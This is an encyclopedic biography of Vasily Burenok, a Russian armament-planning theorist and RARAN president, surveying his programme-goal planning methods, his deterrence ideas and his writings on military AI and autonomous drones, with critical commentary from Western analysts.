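# Vasily Burenok: Russian weapons planner, president of RARAN and writer on military AI

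## Education, career and the institutions he led

Vasily Mikhailovich Burenok (born 19 June 1957) is a Russian major general of the reserve, an engineer, and a theorist of weapons planning. From 2002 to 2014 he directed the 46th Central Research Institute (46th TsNII), the Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons to develop and buy. In 2011 he became president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN), a state academy of weapons scientists and designers. He edits the academy's online journal, Armament and Economics. Since at least 2018 he has written about artificial intelligence in war.

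Burenok's writing on military AI brought him to the attention of NATO. In November 2021 the NATO Defense College in Rome, the alliance's school for senior officers and officials, published *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* by Anya Fink, a research analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States. The paper reviewed an article that Burenok had written for Military Thought, the main journal of the Russian General Staff. Fink found plenty of "breathless" Russian media coverage of military AI and little serious analysis, and she treated Burenok as an exception. She also credited him with earlier influence on Russian strategy. More than a decade before, he had led research on "strategic deterrence through the use of force", a concept about using precision strikes to manage the escalation of a conflict, which has since entered Russian doctrine. His articles therefore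 give outsiders some view of how people close to Russian weapons planning think, though outsiders cannot check how closely the articles match his private advice to the ministry.

Most of the public information about his life comes from bodies he has led. The main biography is a page in Armament and Economics, the journal he edits, and he is the first author of a recent history of RARAN. Ukrainian military intelligence, which has no reason to flatter him, lists him as RARAN's president in its online database War & Sanctions, under *BURENOK Vasily Mikhailovich* (2025). The entry also confirms the year of his birth and adds the day. The journal is the only source for his schooling and honours.

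### Education and military service

Burenok comes from the Chernigov region (Chernihiv in Ukrainian) of what was then Soviet Ukraine. In 1979 he graduated with honours from the higher military engineering school in Kaliningrad, which trained officers for the engineer troops, the branch that builds bridges and fortifications and clears mines. He then took evening courses at the Moscow Institute of Electronic Engineering, graduating in 1984. Such courses were meant for people with day jobs, so he was probably serving in or near Moscow by the early 1980s, though the biography has no date for his arrival at the 46th institute. In 1997 he completed the higher courses of the Military Academy of the General Staff, which prepares officers for the most senior posts, and five years later he was director of the 46th institute.

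Burenok is a doctor of technical sciences, a higher degree in Russia than a PhD in engineering. Russian researchers first become candidates of sciences, which is roughly equivalent to earning a PhD. To earn the doctorate, often many years later, some defend a second, larger dissertation that must open a new line of research or solve a problem of major importance. Burenok's biography doesn't give the year or subject of his dissertation. This may be because Russian weapons research is often classified, but that is a guess.

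### The 46th Central Research Institute

The 46th TsNII studies for the ministry which weapons the forces will need, what each would add and whether the state can pay for them all. This work comes before that of the design bureau and the factory. Burenok's scientific reputation rests on the same subject. His biography describes him as a well-known specialist in programme-goal planning, a method that starts from goals and derives from them a set of projects with dates and budgets.

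Some Western texts wrongly describe Burenok as head of the institute after 2014, the year his directorship ended. Fink, writing in 2021, correctly calls him a former head. The English version of his biography may have caused some of the confusion. It calls him "the head of the 46th Central Research Institute and the Russian Academy", and only the next words make clear that he heads their joint dissertation council, the panel before which researchers defend their theses. Company-register data may also have contributed. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists and company records, has an undated listing of Burenok as an officer of the institute's old legal entity, a state enterprise since replaced by a successor.

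Burenok had been running both the 46th institute and RARAN for about three years when he left the institute's directorship. Fink describes the institute as his intellectual home and his relationship with it as close. The two bodies still share a dissertation council, and Armament and Economics, a RARAN publication, uses the institute's premises on Chukotsky passage in Moscow as its mailing address, according to the publication's *Contacts*.

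### RARAN before Burenok

RARAN's Soviet predecessor, the Academy of Artillery Sciences, existed from 1946 to 1953 and had 45 full members and 50 corresponding members, the junior rank in Russian academies. Burenok and Ivkin (2024), in *Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences*, credit it with laying the foundation for the country's later achievements in rockets and space. V.I. Ivkin works at the academy of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He and Burenok published their history for the thirtieth anniversary of RARAN's revival, in its own journal.

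Weapons scientists began that revival soon after the Soviet Union fell apart. In December 1992 a group of them met at the Bauman technical university in Moscow and set up an organising committee, whose members included the missile designer Sergei Nepobedimy. They were worried about the state of the defence industry and feared that Russia would fall behind other industrial countries in weapons. A founding conference in June 1993 adopted a charter and elected Vladimir Kireev as the first president. President Boris Yeltsin approved the academy on 5 April 1994 by signing Decree No. 661 "on the re-creation" of the academy, a wording chosen to mark the link with the 1946 body.

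Yeltsin's decree gave the academy four tasks:

- research on precision missile, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons, and on electronics and systems for controlling weapons and troops
- the theory and technology of rocket and artillery systems, including those for peaceful use
- a part in drawing up programmes of basic research for future weapons
- the training of specialists for the armed forces and the defence industry.

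A government resolution of July 1995 set RARAN's initial size at 100 full members and 200 corresponding members, with 51 staff in its central office. It also gave members the same stipends as members of the Russian medical academy.

The decree described RARAN as "self-governing", but the state funded it from the beginning. The Defence Ministry and the state committee for the defence industries paid for the 51 staff. Today the academy is a federal state budgetary institution, and register data in OpenSanctions list the Russian government as its owner.

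RARAN has had three presidents in thirty years. Kireev held the post until 2006, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2003) is an outside source for his tenure. Vitaly Panov was president from 2006 to 2011, and Burenok succeeded him.

### RARAN under Burenok

Burenok and Ivkin write that by 2012 the academy had become too narrow for its rank. The state had ranked it with the national academies that cover whole branches of knowledge, but in practice it dealt only with the problems of the missile troops and artillery. Its leadership began work on a new charter that year, and the government approved it on 19 December 2013.

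The new charter gave RARAN a leading role in all military-technical policy (which weapons the state develops and how) and in policy towards the defence industry. It also set out the rights and duties of the government and the Defence Ministry towards the academy. In 1996 the academy had 17 scientific departments, largely modelled on those of its Soviet predecessor. It now has 11, which reflect its wider remit by covering air, naval and space weapons and military economics as well as weapons for land forces.

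The date and number of the government's resolution are easy to verify, but it is harder to establish how much influence the charter gave the academy. Burenok and Ivkin write that it fundamentally changed the character of the academy's work, though they name no weapons decision that RARAN's advice changed. Burenok is also judging a reform from his own presidency.

In 2016 the board of the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that coordinates the ministries and the arms industry, made RARAN the lead scientific organisation for a council of chief designers and appointed Burenok to head the council. A chief designer in the Russian arms industry is the engineer responsible for a whole weapon system, usually within a particular firm. Systems that are good individually can still leave an army with gaps, duplicates and equipment that does not work together, so the council exists to coordinate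 the designers and produce a balanced set of weapons. It covers land warfare outside the nuclear forces: the Ground Forces, the airborne troops, the navy's coastal troops and the National Guard. According to War & Sanctions, Burenok is also a member of the Commission's scientific and technical council.

Much of the academy's other work is advisory. Its members prepare proposals for the State Armament Programme, Russia's long-term plan for developing and buying weapons, and review draft laws, plans and technical proposals. Burenok and Ivkin call these reviews independent, but the academy draws its members from design bureaus, arms manufacturers and Defence Ministry institutes, so the reviewers come from the same circle as the people whose projects they review. The members are highly qualified (more than 200 hold the doctorate), and for classified weapons there may be few competent reviewers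 anywhere else.

Burenok and Ivkin write that Russian forces fighting in Ukraine have actively used developments by the academy's scientists. In May 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said his units had struck a facility linked to RARAN in the occupied town of Snizhne, where Russia was reportedly training drone operators.

### Editor of Armament and Economics

RARAN publishes three periodicals, according to Armament and Economics' *Publisher Information*. The academy's Proceedings date from 1948, in the time of its Soviet predecessor, and cover the theory and design of weapons. Protection and Security, founded in 1997, covers military security, policing and counter-terrorism. Armament and Economics, the youngest, has appeared since 2008, when Burenok was still at the 46th institute. It covers weapons planning, the cost of weapons and the state's orders to the defence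 industry, which are close to his own subjects. Many of his articles have appeared there while he was editor-in-chief, which is a reason to give more weight to his work published elsewhere, such as in Military Thought.

In December 2020 Burenok accepted a "Golden Idea" prize on behalf of the journal Armament and Economics at the Defence Ministry's Patriot exhibition centre, according to the journal's *News*. The national award is for military-technical cooperation, the Russian term for the arms trade and related work with other states. The journal won in a category for publicity and information in support of arms exports, so the prize is evidence of its standing with the defence establishment but little evidence of its scholarly quality.

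### Honours and output

The biography in Armament and Economics credits Burenok with these distinctions:

| Kind | What the biography lists |
|---|---|
| Prizes | Marshal Zhukov State Prize; a prize of the Russian government |
| Titles | Professor; Honoured Science Worker of the Russian Federation |
| Decorations | Order of Honour; 20 medals; "Inventor of the USSR" badge |
| Inventions | 96 inventor's certificates |
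| Writings | More than 400, and 25 monographs, alone or with co-authors |

The biography does not date the awards or cite the decrees that conferred them, so readers cannot tell from it which work earned which prize. The English text also lists a "State Prize of the Government", which confuses two Russian awards. The president confers the State Prize, and the cabinet confers the Government Prize. The award listed is more likely the Government Prize.

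The inventor's certificates suggest that Burenok had an earlier and more practical career than the rest of the record shows. The Soviet state issued them to credit a person with an invention while keeping the right to use it, and patents replaced them in the early 1990s. If the figure of 96 covers only these certificates, Burenok had that many inventions to his name by his mid-thirties, before he became known as a planner. However, the translator may have counted later patents under the same heading. The total for his writings is also uncertain as a measure of his own output, because it includes joint work and the biography does not separate what he wrote alone.

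### Sanctions and present position

The United States sanctioned RARAN on 30 October 2024, in a package against more than 360 organisations and over 30 individuals, reported in Interfax's *U.S. expands anti-Russian sanctions list with hundreds of entities, dozens of individuals* (2024). Ukraine and New Zealand have also sanctioned the academy. Burenok is on the sanctions list of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, according to OpenSanctions.

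He was still publishing in 2026, the year he turned 69. Armament and Economics' *Content No.1(75) 2026* (2026) lists him as lead author of an article on protecting the country's infrastructure from drone attacks. In the next issue, Burenok, Lavrinov and Babkin (2026) argued in *The New Look of the Weapon System* that the forces now need commercial products alongside purpose-built weapons, and that Russian law does not yet regulate how such products are developed and supplied. It is less certain whether he is still president of RARAN in late 2026. The latest dated source that lists him in the post is his War & Sanctions entry, updated on 24 February 2025. Register data in OpenSanctions also list him as president, but without a date.

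## His work on armament programme planning

A new aircraft or missile system can take a decade or more to develop, so planners commit money before they know what an enemy will have, what engineers will be able to build or how large the budget will be. Soviet planners began moving to programme-goal planning in 1958 to handle these unknowns. Russia still uses the method, which is Burenok's speciality.

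Burenok (2010), in *Technical and Technological Foundations of the Development of Weapons and Military Equipment*, argued that technology limits what any such plan can achieve, because armies can only ask for improvements within a basic technology that already exists. Nobody could have asked a Stone Age armourer for a sharp, light, strong stone sword. Nineteenth-century generals asked for and got guns with more range and accuracy, but none of them thought to ask for shells that steer themselves. New basic technologies come from fundamental research, which is expensive and often fails, and nobody can schedule its results. Burenok concluded that the state has to take the lead, because private capital goes where returns are highest. If he is right, a ten-year plan will work better for improving known weapons than for obtaining new kinds.

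### From threats to orders

The State Armament Programme is the main product of this planning. Burenok (2025), in *Program-Oriented Planning Problems in Current Conditions*, defines it as an economically rational ten-year plan with the resources to carry it out. Five-year plans for research and development and yearly plans for deliveries put it into practice. In outline, the method runs as follows:

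1. The General Staff and the ministry's research institutes forecast threats, technology and the economy.
2. Planners derive the tasks of the forces from the threats, such as protecting a number of sites from cruise missiles.
3. They work out what capabilities those tasks require and what existing weapons lack.
4. They list candidates for filling each gap: a new design, an upgrade, or more of a weapon already in production.
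5. They estimate what each candidate will cost and when it will be ready.
6. They select the set that best meets the tasks within the budget. This set becomes the State Armament Programme.
7. Each year the ministry turns one year's slice of the programme into the state defence order, from which contracts with industry follow.
8. Officials compare results with the programme and correct one or the other.

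The weak point of this planning is the age of the forecasts. In *Analysis of Methodological Problems of Information Support for the Management of Armament Development*, Paramonov and Chumichkin (2010) reported that the common set of planning data had to be ready one year and ten months before a programme began, and parts of it two and a half years before. They warned that the situation could change so much in the meantime that actions based on the data would no longer fit it. Without a revision, the final year of a ten-year programme would rest on forecasts about twelve years old.

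### Choosing within a budget

Burenok, Babkin and Lavrinov (2021), in *The Mechanism of Technical Equipment of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation*, write that planners find the programme by solving an optimisation problem under stated conditions and limits. Neither that article nor Burenok's of 2025 prints the problem itself. In its simplest textbook form it is:

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₖxₖ, while c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ ≤ B

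Here k is the number of candidate projects, vⱼ is the military value of project j, cⱼ is its cost and B is the budget. The symbol xⱼ equals 1 if the state funds the project and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the budget is 100 billion roubles and there are three candidates. All the numbers are invented.

| Project | Cost (billion roubles) | Military value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A: long-range missile | 70 | 60 |
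| B: reconnaissance drone | 50 | 45 |
| C: radio network | 40 | 35 |

The missile has the highest value of the three, but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others. The drone and the radio network together cost 90 billion and are worth 80 points, so the method selects them instead of the missile. If the drone's cost was underestimated and turns out to be 65 billion, the pair exceeds the budget and the missile alone becomes the best choice. The state may not discover this until it has spent several years' money on the drone.

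Real choices are harder, because the value of one weapon often depends on another (a missile is of little use without a way to find targets) and because someone has to assign a number to military value. In *A Method for Optimising Target Requirements in Programme-Goal Planning*, published in the journal Burenok edits, Buravlev (2025) weighs effectiveness against cost using Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for finding the best result under a constraint. Buravlev calls the mathematics impeccable but concedes that estimation is difficult in practice.

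### When the programme and reality diverge

Burenok and his co-authors focused mostly on the last step, revision, in their 2021 article. They call the planned year-by-year make-up of the country's weapons the "programme trajectory". In practice, the yearly defence orders produce a different trajectory, and officials normally try to bring it back towards the plan. Burenok and his colleagues argue that this can be a mistake, because the planned trajectory was the best one only under the conditions its drafters assumed, while each yearly order takes account of current prices and of tasks that have arisen since.

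They still want a long-term plan. They propose keeping to it until a "splitting point", when the programme's built-in reserves can no longer absorb an outside shock. Planners would then have to establish why the two trajectories had diverged before solving the optimisation problem again under the new conditions. A change in the outside world calls for a new trajectory, but if the planners' own methods were at fault, correcting them may be enough.

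Under the procedure they suggest, the ministry's institutes would make a yearly list of projects that had strayed from the plan by more than a set threshold. The institutes and the ordering departments would analyse the causes together, and a responsible official would decide whether to amend the programme. The article gives no values for the thresholds and no worked example. This is a serious gap, because a threshold set too low would turn the programme into a record of whatever the yearly orders bought, while one set too high would change little.

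### Planning during the war in Ukraine

The method's users had not planned for the strain the full-scale invasion of Ukraine put on it. Burenok writes that its long rounds of drafting and approval were acceptable in peacetime but not in war, when weapons and tactics change quickly. The authorities simplified testing, gave chief designers more freedom to choose components and postponed the next State Armament Programme, which in 2021 he had expected to cover 2024 to 2033.

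Burenok considers the Second World War, when Soviet planners cut the planning period to a month and mostly reacted to events. He rejects a full return to that approach, known as situational management, because the state would lose control over the balance between different weapons. As a compromise, he proposes planning the nuclear forces and the navy largely as before. For the other forces, the programme would name only the most expensive items, such as aircraft, tanks and air defence systems. The remaining money would be pooled in "group lines" for each type of weapon, so officials could move funds as needs changed.

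He also gives rules for calculating the size of these lines from wartime spending. He states them in words, which translate into symbols as follows:

- Yearly sum for replacing and repairing losses: M = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n
- Group line for the same purpose: R = highest c − lowest c
- Yearly group line for upgrades during the war: U = highest u

For one type of weapon, cₜ is the spending on replacement and repair in year t of the war, uₜ is the spending on upgrades in that year, and n is the number of years with data. The development and mass production of future weapons would still be planned using the older methods.

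If spending over three years were 40, 70 and 100 billion roubles, M, the average, would be 70 billion and R, the difference between the highest and lowest years, would be 60 billion. Their sum, 130 billion, is more than was spent in the highest year. The sum can never be less than the highest year's spending, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest figure in it. But the rules use only past spending. If spending had been 70 billion every year, R would be zero and there would be no reserve for an unexpected increase.

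Gennady Lavrinov, a frequent co-author of Burenok's, has since built on the group lines. His *Program and Situational Management of Weapons System Development under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a programme that fixes the path of the most important weapons and keeps a "fan" of options for the rest. Officials would switch between these options in the yearly order. Lavrinov warns that when uncertainty is high enough, an ordinary reserve becomes pointless because it would have to be unreasonably large.

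### The monographs

Four books mark the development of the method. Catalogue entries and later articles that cite the books indicate what they cover:

- *Theory and Practice of Planning and Managing Armament Development* (2004), with V.M. Lyapunov and V.I. Mudrov, is probably where the splitting-point idea comes from. The 2021 article credits the idea to work done during a financial crisis, but its reference numbers are out of step with its list of sources, so the link to this book is an inference.
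- *Defense Production Control Mechanisms* (2006), with Lavrinov and E.Yu. Khrustalev, is a 304-page book from the academic publisher Nauka. It deals with managing military production under risk. According to the 2021 article, the work on risk from this period concentrated on financial and economic dangers, which left out sudden changes in technology or in the tasks of the forces.
- *Development of Military Technologies of the 21st Century* (2009), with A.A. Ivlev and V.Yu. Korchak, runs to 623 pages. Lavrinov cites it for applying programme-goal planning to the basic technologies from which later weapons will come.
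- *Methodology of Programme-Goal Planning of Weapons System Development at the Present Stage* (2013), which Burenok edited, has 520 pages. He cites it as part of the work that had almost completed the method by the mid-2010s.

The 2006 book also had a reviewer outside the Defence Ministry, V.E. Dementiev of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Central Economic Mathematical Institute. His review, *A new concept of military-economic support of plans of development* (2007), appeared in an economics journal.

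### Deterrence by precision strike

What a state needs to buy depends on how it plans to fight, and Burenok also worked on that question. In 2007 he and O.B. Achasov published an article called "Non-nuclear Deterrence" in Military Thought. A threat to answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy both sides. Long-range precision missiles offer a step short of that. A state can use them to hit a few valuable targets and show that it could hit many more, to press its opponent to stop. This is the logic of the "strategic deterrence through the use of force" that Fink links to Burenok.

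Western analysts describe how such ideas entered official thinking. *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (Kofman, Fink and Edmonds 2020) lists the limited use of force among the key concepts of Russian "strategic deterrence", which combines military and non-military measures and applies from peacetime to nuclear war. Akimenko (2021), writing for Chatham House, the London policy institute, says Russia formally adopted non-nuclear deterrence in its 2014 Military Doctrine, backed by advances in conventional weapons. These dates fit Fink's account of Burenok's influence, but they are not evidence of how much of the doctrine is his, since many Russian officers and researchers took part in the same debate, according to a companion report by Fink and Kofman (2020).

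The concept is also dangerous because an opponent may mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack and escalate instead of stopping.

### The programmes' record

President Putin's Decree No. 603 of May 2012 instructed the government to raise the share of modern weapons in the forces to 70 percent by 2020. This target is a weak test of planning, because "modern" can include upgraded Soviet equipment. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, found that Russian industry had a limited ability to produce genuinely new systems and that many of the "new" ones went back to Soviet designs of the 1980s and 1990s. The Moscow Times (2017) similarly reported that the earlier modernisation programme had succeeded in upgrading old equipment, but that drones, smart weapons, communications and automated command remained problems. Burenok's 2010 argument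 would roughly predict this pattern, in which planners got improvements to known weapons more easily than new kinds.

The record includes some success. Bendett and colleagues credit Russia with creating a full industrial base for drones and electronic warfare after the 2008 war with Georgia exposed its weakness in both. However, planners are supposed to find such gaps before a war starts.

Funding was a problem from early on. Wilk's *Financial Prospects of the Russian Armament Programme* (2012) described a dispute in Moscow over whether the state could pay for its plans in another economic crisis. The draft budget of July 2012 raised defence spending by 25.8 percent in 2013 and a further 18.2 percent in 2014. Prices also rose, and Esaulov, in *On the Problems of Establishing Market Relations in the Russian Defence Industry*, called for planning methods better suited to a market economy.

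Burenok and colleagues consider it obvious that a good part of the arms industry's debts came from errors in setting goals and from forced departures from the armament programme, but they offer no breakdown. They report that the state repaid about 800 billion roubles of defence companies' loans in 2016 and another 200 billion in 2017. In 2019 it decided to restructure a further 750 billion and wrote off half of that. Their article also describes two other possible causes of the debts that better forecasting would not fix. Companies accept state contracts on any terms and then try to change the terms in their favour, and mergers have reduced competition.

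In 2010 Burenok published an article on correcting the State Armament Programme while it was under way. In 2021 he and his colleagues were still proposing a procedure for doing so. Lavrinov wrote in 2026 that officials adjusted dates, costs and quantities through the yearly orders, but that Russia still made almost no use of situational management in developing its weapons, mainly because nobody had worked out the method in detail.

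## How he defines military AI and what he expects of it

Burenok argued in 2010 that armies can ask only for better versions of technology that already exists. By April 2021 he saw AI as a candidate for the next basic technology. He wrote in Military Thought that it could change armed struggle and also, in Fink's translation, "the whole essence of power confrontation between states", including its economic, information and cyber sides.

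Burenok had been publishing on military AI for three years before his 2021 article in Military Thought, which Fink describes as a primer. In 2018 he wrote the opening article of the year's first issue of Armament and Economics with R.A. Durnev and K.Yu. Kryukov. The journal's English title for it is "Reasonable Arms", while Fink translates the phrase as "Smart weapons". The Russian adjective, *razumnoye*, describes something capable of reason, which is more than "smart" usually means when applied to a weapon. In 2020 he published an article on a new paradigm of confrontation between states.

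### Automation and intellectualisation

Burenok opens the 2021 article by criticizing a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing to use the term AI for almost any system with simple programmed commands. He thought this did practical harm because people who cannot tell AI from control software may never develop real AI, which is far harder to build than even the most complex control system.

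Burenok distinguishes automation from intellectualisation. An automated system follows fixed algorithms that its designers wrote for situations they foresaw. An intellectualised system can make decisions when the situation is changing quickly and the information is incomplete and of mixed kinds. It also learns, adapts and improves its own software, even writing new programs for situations that its algorithms do not cover. For example, an air defence system that fires at anything above a set speed on a set course is automated, however quickly it reacts. To count as AI in Burenok's sense, it would have to deal with a kind of target that nobody had described to it, and do better the next time.

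The distinction is familiar, as Fink says, but many systems don't fall clearly on either side of it. Engineers often train an image-recognition program on thousands of pictures of tanks, then freeze it before installing it in a drone, so it learns nothing more in the field. Such a program meets Burenok's requirement of "self-learning" only if training in the laboratory counts.

His wording has also varied. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, cite a 2018 piece in the Russian defence magazine Arsenal Otechestva for his view that intuition, adaptability and self-learning define AI. The 2021 definition that Fink quotes leaves out intuition, which makes it easier to use, because an engineer can test whether a machine adapts but would struggle to test it for intuition.

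### Why command is harder than weapons

Burenok considers it easier to build a weapon run by algorithms than to automate the command of forces, because a weapon has a narrow task. A commander works with partial information about many things at once, and situations in battle do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms to suit them all. In 2021 he concluded that automation could so far only prepare the initial information on which a commander decides.

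This is a good argument against fixed rules, but it is weaker against machines that learn, because they are built to handle cases that differ from those in their training. They do need past cases that usefully resemble the new ones, and Burenok does not discuss how much resemblance is enough. Military academies still teach old battles even though human officers have the same difficulty.

### Would a general military AI be irrational?

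Burenok expected military AI to stay specialised, as automated systems were. He wrote that "it makes no sense" to create a system that handles a wide range of tasks, as a person does, because it would take too much labour to build and would work inefficiently.

The point about labour has become less convincing. By 2026 the leading AI models were general-purpose, and a single model could write software, work on mathematics, interpret images and summarise documents. Training one is very expensive, but its developer spreads the cost over a huge number of civilian users, so an army that adapts the finished model does not have to pay the full cost. Burenok and his colleagues argued for using commercial products in 2026, and their argument weakens this point too.

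His point about efficiency holds up better. A small drone has little room for batteries and processors, and it may have to recognise a vehicle in a fraction of a second while the enemy jams its radio link. A compact program trained for that one job is often the sensible choice. The success of general models in offices and laboratories shows that building one system for many tasks is practical, which Burenok doubted, but not that such a system could command troops in war, where an opponent deliberately feeds it false information and errors kill people.

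### Where he expects AI to be useful

Burenok lists nine military uses of AI. Several concern fighting directly: robotic weapons with different degrees of autonomy, reconnaissance, the command of forces, and attack and defence in computer networks. Others are propaganda and counter-propaganda, forecasts of the military and political situation, logistics, and checks on the condition of equipment and buildings to prevent accidents.

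Fink's table lists the ninth area as "construction activity", which is probably a mistranslation of *konstruktorskaya deyatelnost*, the work of a design engineer. She describes it as using technical documents and technology trends to work out what future weapons should look like. This area is the closest to Burenok's own profession of armament planning. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian military writers in general share this interest, and connect AI with procurement more directly than their Chinese counterparts do.

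Burenok says the worldwide priorities for military AI include software that combines sound, images and electronic signals to identify threats and targets. He also lists the control of groups of robots, including swarms in the air, at sea and in space, and systems that assign targets to weapons and revise the assignments as the battle changes.

He is more speculative about quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster than ordinary machines. He writes that, combined with AI, they could help design weapons, materials and strategies. He also writes that a working quantum computer could break an opponent's military encryption almost instantly, which is too broad a claim. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that many systems use to exchange keys, but known quantum attacks are much less effective against the symmetric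 ciphers that protect the messages themselves.

Five tasks, in his view, still stood between developers and working military AI, in Russia and elsewhere:

1. Collect knowledge about politics, armies and technology and put it into a form in which a machine can identify threats and propose ways to counter them or reduce tension.
2. Study how people reason from mixed information in combat, and reproduce that reasoning in programs.
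3. Let people and machines communicate in natural language, including informal orders given when lives are at risk.
4. Build methods of planning and control that draw on stored knowledge and on a constant flow of new data, from reconnaissance reports to the weather.
5. Make systems learn as they work, so that they accumulate skills and generalise from them.

Fink finds the list daunting and expects the tasks to take a long time. Much of the list reflects an older approach to AI, in which specialists write down what experts know and programmers turn it into rules. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the most developed Soviet and Russian command systems work this way and do not learn. Language models handle the third task differently, by training on enormous quantities of text, and by 2026 ordinary conversation with a machine was routine. Understanding a shouted, half-finished order over a bad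 radio link is harder. In Burenok's definition, the fifth task separates AI from automation.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 allowed Burenok to check such forecasts against a real war. In *On the Prospects for the Weapons, Military and Special Equipment Development*, Burenok (2024) concluded from open sources that many of them had failed. By his account, armies with more vehicles than ever were advancing more slowly than in the First World War, partly because neither side could gather a large force unseen. Piloted aircraft had to stay out of reach of air defences, and drones had become a decisive or nearly decisive part of the weapons system.

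The main lesson Burenok drew for AI was about speed. He describes a chain in which one unit finds a target and all the others learn of it at once. The system then chooses a weapon, strikes, checks the result and reports it to everyone. He wants people removed from this chain as far as possible, because they slow target assignment enough for a mobile enemy to escape.

His evidence is the software that Ukraine uses. A program from the American company Palantir combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and recommends how to strike the targets it finds. Primer AI, another American firm, supplies tools that analyse large amounts of information for commanders. The Ukrainian system Delta gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, and Kropyva, originally an artillery program, provides maps and navigation and lets users exchange reconnaissance data. As Burenok describes them, these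 systems inform and advise people, and he mentions AI only when discussing Primer. They are good evidence that faster information helps, but they do not show that an army gains by taking people out of the decision.

The same article contains a strong reason for caution, though Burenok does not connect it with his proposal. The air over the front is so full of drones, aircraft, missiles and birds that radar operators struggle to tell whose objects they are seeing. Fitting drones with the secret identification equipment that piloted aircraft carry would be technically easy, but the enemy would inevitably capture some of it, so losing a drone to friendly fire might be the lesser harm. Burenok adds that ground forces need identification too, down to the single soldier, especially in cities. A strike chain with few people in it would depend on solving this identification problem.

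### Autonomous drones in the 2025 articles

Burenok (2025) describes drones on the Ukrainian side in *New Technologies in a Special Military Operation*, whose title uses Moscow's official name for the war. The American reconnaissance drone V-BAT can fly for up to 11 hours, and its software is meant to let it work without satellite navigation or a radio link and direct other drones. He recounts a flight in August 2024 in which a V-BAT went about 100 km into Russian-held territory, found a Buk air defence system, called in a rocket strike on it and returned. The operator of the Bolt, a small quadcopter from the American firm Anduril, marks an area on a screen, enters the task and launches the drone, which is supposed to finish the task even if it loses contact.

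Burenok worries most that Ukraine could link such systems. A V-BAT could find targets and pass them to a group of armed Bolts, forming what he calls an "aerial minefield". A Ukrainian drone called Dovbush, which can carry six small attack drones, could extend their reach. For defence, Ukraine could connect its network of 10,000 acoustic sensors, which listen for approaching drones, to German Tytan interceptors that steer themselves. He presents these combinations as possibilities, though perhaps not distant ones, and notes that Ukrainian companies had collected two million hours of drone video for training AI.

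The article relies heavily on press reports and manufacturers' claims about their products. Burenok marks some of these claims as unconfirmed, but not consistently. He says the Bolt appeared on the battlefield in 2024, citing a news item about its presentation in the United States. He also concludes that every drone he reviewed is due to get AI-based autonomous control, although he doesn't mention this in his description of the Dovbush. In 2021 he objected to the loose use of the term "AI", but here he adopts the manufacturers' use of it without asking whether any of these machines learns or adapts as his definition requires.

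Later that year, Burenok (2025) extended the argument to all land warfare in *Battlefield Robotization*. He wrote that tanks had become armoured artillery that fires from cover, and that drones had stopped ordinary lorries from supplying troops within 20 to 40 km of the front. He expects remotely controlled robots, possibly including four-legged "robot dogs", to make up assault units before long. He argued that the time between finding a target and checking the effect of a strike had shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now played a "negative role" by slowing the process. He wants AI to take over analysing the situation and preparing decisions as far as possible.

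He is frank about how much is missing. Most robots still perform tactical tasks, and no army has yet used groups of them together for real combat tasks in unpredictable surroundings. He proposes to begin with a library of scenarios, each a set of typical combat episodes:

1. The control system compares a new mission with the stored scenarios and picks the closest.
2. It simulates the fighting repeatedly with the data of the actual mission and estimates how well each version would work.
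3. It selects the best plan for the group.

Developers would first test the scenarios in simulation and then with real robots on training grounds and in exercises.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with his 2021 argument. If situations in battle do not repeat, the closest scenario in the library may not be close enough. Matching a mission to a stored template is also nearer to automation than to intellectualisation, though the simulation step allows some adaptation. Burenok offers the method only as a suitable way to start, and it may work for limited jobs such as clearing a minefield. It is harder to defend for larger operations, because in 2026 he and colleagues wrote that every operation is now in effect unique and that planners can no longer work from templates.

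They also give people a bigger part than the robotisation article does. They argue that success depends on inventive planners who see unexpected uses for ordinary things, and give the example of Ukrainian drones that carry a modem with a Russian SIM card and navigate by connecting to Russian mobile phone masts. The article also predicts vast numbers of cheap and increasingly autonomous drones, but that passage summarises the views of other experts.

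Between 2021 and 2025, Burenok's position changed considerably on the strike cycle and much less on the planning of operations. In his 2021 account, the machine prepared information and the commander decided. By 2025 he wanted the machine to prepare the decision as well, and he saw the person as a source of delay. He does not say who would approve a prepared decision or how long that person would have to reject it. If the cycle takes seconds, approval could become a formality. His earlier legal concerns are also absent from the war articles. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021) had described eight problems of compliance with international humanitarian law.

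### How Western analysts read him

Fink recommends the 2021 article to Western readers as important, but points out that Burenok never compares Russia's military AI programmes with those of other countries. He names the United States and China as the countries putting the most effort into military AI, then discusses only American programmes, including work on self-learning systems, on countering an enemy's autonomous weapons and on internet propaganda. Fink grants that a direct military comparison is difficult because the countries concentrate on different capabilities, but in the civilian field Russia's AI sector clearly lags behind those of the United States and China in size and scope. The omission matters because the article is about a "new technological race" but doesn't tell readers where Russia stands in it.

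Puranen and Kukkola go further than Fink and call him "the leading Russian military AI theorist", but they do so in passing, in a survey of Russian and Chinese military writing, and don't explain the ranking. In their survey, Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command, whereas many Chinese authors expect people and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence". Burenok's 2021 article fits the Russian pattern. His call to take people out of the strike chain fits it less well, and the survey's Russian sources end in October 2024, before his 2025 articles appeared. Some of his colleagues make bolder claims, for instance that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, but Burenok's war articles contain no such figure.

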